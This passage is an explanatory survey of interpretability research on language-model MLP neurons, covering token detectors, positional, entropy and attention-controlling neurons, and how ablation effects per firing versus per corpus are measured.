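Voita and colleagues examined the output weights of OPT's token detectors, which are neurons that fire almost only on one word or its variants. These neurons promoted plausible next words, as expected, but over 80% of them also suppressed the tokens that trigger them. For example, the "school" detector lowers the scores of "school", "School" and "schools" more than it raises the score of "district".

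In the first layer, the residual stream at each position mainly represents the current token, but by the last layer it has to represent a prediction of the next one. Researchers had assumed that information about the current token gets buried under what each layer adds. Voita and colleagues argue that the model also removes this information explicitly, and they believe they have found the first example of a mechanism specialized for removing information.

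Each detector responds to one word and suppresses only that word, but detectors of "title", "weather" and "school" all perform the same operation. These neurons are therefore specialized in what they detect, but they contribute to a general task, because the model has to turn a representation of the current token into a prediction on every kind of text.

The 80% figure reflects only the direction of the effect, so weak suppression counts as much as strong suppression. An unrelated output vector would point away from a given token about half the time. For the "weather" detector, the fragments "antry" and "bart" are slightly more suppressed than "weather" itself. Voita and colleagues did not ablate the detectors, so their result doesn't show how much the model's predictions depend on this suppression.

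Frequently firing neurons, not just rarely firing ones, may remove the information that activates them. Gurnee and colleagues compared the input and output weights of every neuron in three small models. Almost all neurons with very high firing rates had input and output weights that pointed in nearly opposite directions, with cosine similarities as low as about −0.8. When such a neuron fires, it subtracts some of the direction that activated it. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network, and the researchers say they don't fully understand the pattern.

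### Neurons that respond to position

The neurons in OPT that fire only at the first few token positions led Voita and colleagues to search for positional neurons in general. They calculated the mutual information between firing and position as follows:

*I* = (1/*T*) × sum over positions of [*f*_pos ln(*f*_pos / *f*) + (1 − *f*_pos) ln((1 − *f*_pos) / (1 − *f*))]

Here *T* is the number of positions (2,048), *f*_pos is the neuron's firing rate at a given position, and *f* is its overall rate. If the neuron fires equally often at every position, *I* is zero. If it always fires in the first half of the context and never in the second, every position contributes ln 2, so *I* reaches its maximum, about 0.69.

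Their cutoff of 0.05 excludes the positional neurons that fire most rarely, including some of the kind that prompted the search. With natural logarithms, even a neuron whose firing depends only on position has to fire on about 0.9% of tokens to pass, so one that fires only at the first 17 positions would fail.

Many of the neurons that passed in the smaller OPT models fire in regular bands of positions. Ten of these in the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model have similar bands at different offsets, which together cover every position. The larger models have no banded neurons. Their neurons follow broader patterns, such as firing only before or after a certain position.

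The outputs of strongly positional neurons did not seem to promote any meaningful set of tokens. Many researchers think of MLP neurons as memories that recognize a pattern in the text and promote likely next words. Voita and colleagues point out that positional neurons don't fit this view. Position is useful information for every kind of text, so a positional neuron with a narrow trigger may well contribute to general computation. But the study doesn't establish this, because it doesn't trace how later layers use the neurons' output.

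### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Large weights suggest that a neuron is useful, so Gurnee and colleagues examined the neurons with the largest weights. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had the 15th-largest weights in the model. But its direct effect on the token scores varied less from token to token than any other neuron's, so it seemed to do almost nothing, judging by its output weights alone.

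It works through the final normalization step, which rescales the residual stream before the model scores the tokens. Suppose the stream has a length of 10 and the neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at a right angle to it, in a direction that barely affects any score. The total length becomes 20. Normalization divides by a quantity proportional to this length, so every score is half of what it would have been:

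| Token | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 87% | 2 | 67% |
| B | 2 | 12% | 1 | 24% |
| C | 0 | 2% | 0 | 9% |

The ranking stays the same, but the prediction becomes less confident. Its entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, rises from 0.44 to 0.83 nats. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron with this effect an entropy neuron. When they raised the neuron's activation, entropy rose and the correct token's rank hardly changed. A neuron in the previous layer writes in almost the opposite direction and lowers entropy.

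Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that GPT-2 small has about a dozen directions in its residual stream that barely affect any token's score. The model's entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. To test whether these neurons act through the normalization, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average, first letting the normalization adjust and then holding its scale fixed. Fixing the scale removed roughly 80% of the effect for the clearest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B.

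One of GPT-2 small's entropy neurons seems to reduce the loss from confident mistakes. In a passage containing the word fragment "Mes", the model wrongly assigned a high probability to "otherapy" as the next token, and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss. The table shows why this can be worthwhile. Halving the scores raises the loss by 0.26 nats if A is correct, but lowers it by 1.73 nats if C is correct.

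Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which shift each token's score according to how common the token is. One in Pythia-410M lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. Both kinds of neuron therefore affect the whole vocabulary.

Neither paper reports how often entropy neurons fire. Gurnee and colleagues computed a firing rate for every neuron in GPT-2 medium, so they could have looked up the rate of that model's entropy neuron. Without those rates, entropy neurons show that a neuron can have a general effect, but not that a rarely firing neuron can.

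The best candidate for a neuron that fires rarely but affects predictions of all kinds of words is another entropy neuron in GPT-2 small. It fires strongly only on the first few tokens of a repeated passage. If "Mr. Smith" appears early in a text and "Mr." appears again later, the next word may be "Smith" or a different name. The neuron makes the model less confident at this point, whatever the repeated words are. However, its firing rate may not be low, because it may also have many weak activations elsewhere that could count as firing.

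### Neurons that turn off attention heads

An attention layer consists of several heads. For each token, a head takes a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones, with weights that add up to 1. Many heads often put nearly all their weight on the beginning marker. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, the marker's output vector is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so attending to the marker shrinks the head's output. If the weight on the marker rises from 50% to 95%, the contribution from all other tokens falls to a tenth of what it was.

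Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that control this. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token it could attend to, and gives more weight to better matches. A neuron can increase attention to the marker by pushing the query toward the marker's key. The researchers scored each pair of a neuron and a head by

*h* = *v* · (*W*_Qᵀ*k*_marker)

where *v* is the neuron's output vector scaled to length 1, *W*_Q is the matrix that produces the head's queries, and *k*_marker is the marker's key. A positive score means that the neuron should turn the head down.

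For one attention head in layer 5, they took the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 and removed its contribution from that head's input only. As predicted, the head's attention to the marker fell and its output grew. They give five more examples of neurons that increase or decrease a head's output in this way.

Projecting the neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary would miss this effect, because the neuron changes which positions an attention head attends to, not which tokens score highly. The paper gives no firing rates for these neurons and doesn't show that their effect is general, which depends on what the head does when it is active.

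### First-token neurons

Other neurons fire on the marker itself. Gurnee and colleagues found that these include most of the neurons with the very largest weights in GPT-2 medium. A neuron that fires only on the marker has a firing rate of about 0.2% in 512-token contexts, which is often a good reason to exclude the marker when calculating firing rates. But excluding it from an ablation could hide the neuron's effects on the rest of the text.

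In GPT-2, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the residual stream at the marker that starts each text is always the same, and the neurons that fire there always add the same vectors. Every later token can attend to the marker, and each head uses that residual stream to compute the marker's key and what the marker adds to the head's output. The neurons that fire on the marker can therefore affect how easily heads turn off at all 511 later positions.

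This follows from the architecture, but the experiments described above don't measure how large the effect is. Gurnee and colleagues removed neurons at later tokens, not at the marker. Removing the marker neurons one at a time might also have little effect, because many are near-duplicates and the rest could produce much the same result. A better test would ablate the whole group at the marker and measure the loss on every later token.

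Stolfo and colleagues showed that turning off an attention head can have large effects later in the model. They turned off one head in GPT-2 small by forcing it to attend only to the marker while the model read repeated text. The average activation of the hedging neuron fell from about 9 to about 4.

### Rare-token neurons

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, use the term "rare-token neurons" for neurons in the last MLP layer that have an unusually large effect on how well the model predicts rare tokens. The definition doesn't involve how often the neurons fire. To measure the effect, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average on a sample of 25,088 tokens and measured the absolute change in loss on rare tokens. They counted tokens below the 15th percentile of frequency as rare, but left out the very rarest because those behaved inconsistently.

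With the neurons ranked by this effect, its size mostly declined smoothly, but about 1% of the neurons formed a plateau well above the trend. Common tokens showed no such plateau. An earlier paper, *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), set the cutoff at the 50th percentile and kept only correctly spelled English words. With these criteria, the plateau in Pythia-410M contained 1.7% of the neurons.

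A neuron could fire on half of all tokens and still belong to this group. Entropy neurons are likely candidates because rare tokens often have low probabilities, and a change in confidence can affect the loss most when the model gave the correct token a low probability, as in the example with three tokens.

A neuron that almost never fires would probably not qualify as influential in a sample as small as 25,088 tokens, even if its rare firings mattered a great deal. A neuron that fires on one token in 100,000 has a 78% chance of never firing in that sample, and it would then seem to have almost no influence.

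### Effects per firing and per corpus

Researchers usually report the effect of an ablation as an average over all tokens in a corpus. If a neuron affects only the predictions at the tokens where it fires, then

corpus average = firing rate × average effect per firing

The same corpus average can describe very different neurons:

| Firing rate | Effect per firing | Corpus average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 nats | 0.0005 nats |
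| 50% | 0.001 nats | 0.0005 nats |

Removing the first neuron divides the probability of the correct token by about 1.6 whenever the neuron would have fired. Removing the second changes that probability by only 0.1%. The two would rank equally by average effect across the corpus, and a neuron with the first one's effect per firing but a firing rate of 0.001% would rank far below both.

The corpus average is still the right measure of how much worse the model would be overall without the neuron. To show what a neuron does, researchers should also report its effect per firing and the number of firings in the sample.

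If a neuron affects later tokens, its effect per firing has to include the effect on those tokens. For example, if a neuron fires only on the marker and removing it raises the loss by 0.01 nats on each of the 511 later tokens, its single firing lowers the total loss by about 5.1 nats. Measuring only the prediction at the marker would miss this entire effect.

A neuron's effect can also differ between kinds of text. If a neuron fires 900 times on web pages with an effect of 0.1 nats, and 100 times on legal documents with an effect of 4.1 nats, its average effect per firing is 0.5 nats, which describes neither kind of text well. The hedging neuron in GPT-2 small is a real example. When Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, keeping the neuron's activation from rising above its normal level reduced entropy by up to 70%. On natural text with short repeated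 phrases, the reduction was at most 20%.

The hedging neuron also shows why the direction of each change matters. If a neuron raises the loss by 0.02 nats on 95% of tokens and lowers it by 0.38 nats on the other 5%, its average effect is zero. Stolfo and colleagues and Liu and colleagues avoid this cancellation by averaging absolute changes, but an absolute change doesn't show whether the neuron helped or harmed the prediction. Reporting increases and decreases in loss separately would avoid the cancellation and keep that information.

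### Ablating universal neurons

Nandan and colleagues found that setting GPT-2 small's universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions much more than setting the others to zero. They measured the change by the increase in loss and by KL divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the original ones. The result held when they changed the threshold for universality from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6.

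Ablating universal neurons one layer at a time had by far the largest effect in the first layer. Those neurons may include many token detectors, but positional neurons are also concentrated in the early layers. A change in the first layer can also grow as it passes through later layers, but location alone doesn't explain the result, because ablating non-universal neurons in the same layer had little effect.

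The size of the comparison group is unclear. The results section describes ablating "all non-universal neurons", which would be about 95% of the model's neurons, but the methods section calls them "control (non-universal) neurons" and doesn't say how many there were. If the control group was the same size as the universal group, the result is plausible and shows that universal neurons matter more on average. If it contained 95% of all neurons, the model could do without nearly all of its MLP neurons, which would be very surprising.

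The experiment also can't show how important each firing is, because it averages over all tokens and ablates many neurons at once. Universal neurons tend to fire less often than others, so the reported averages could understate their effect per firing. But a few frequently firing neurons, such as detectors of plural nouns, could account for most of the effect. To find out, researchers could sort the universal neurons in each layer by firing rate, ablate equally large groups, and divide each group's total effect by its number of firings. Doing the same for non-universal neurons with matching firing rates would separate the effect of firing rarely from that of being universal.
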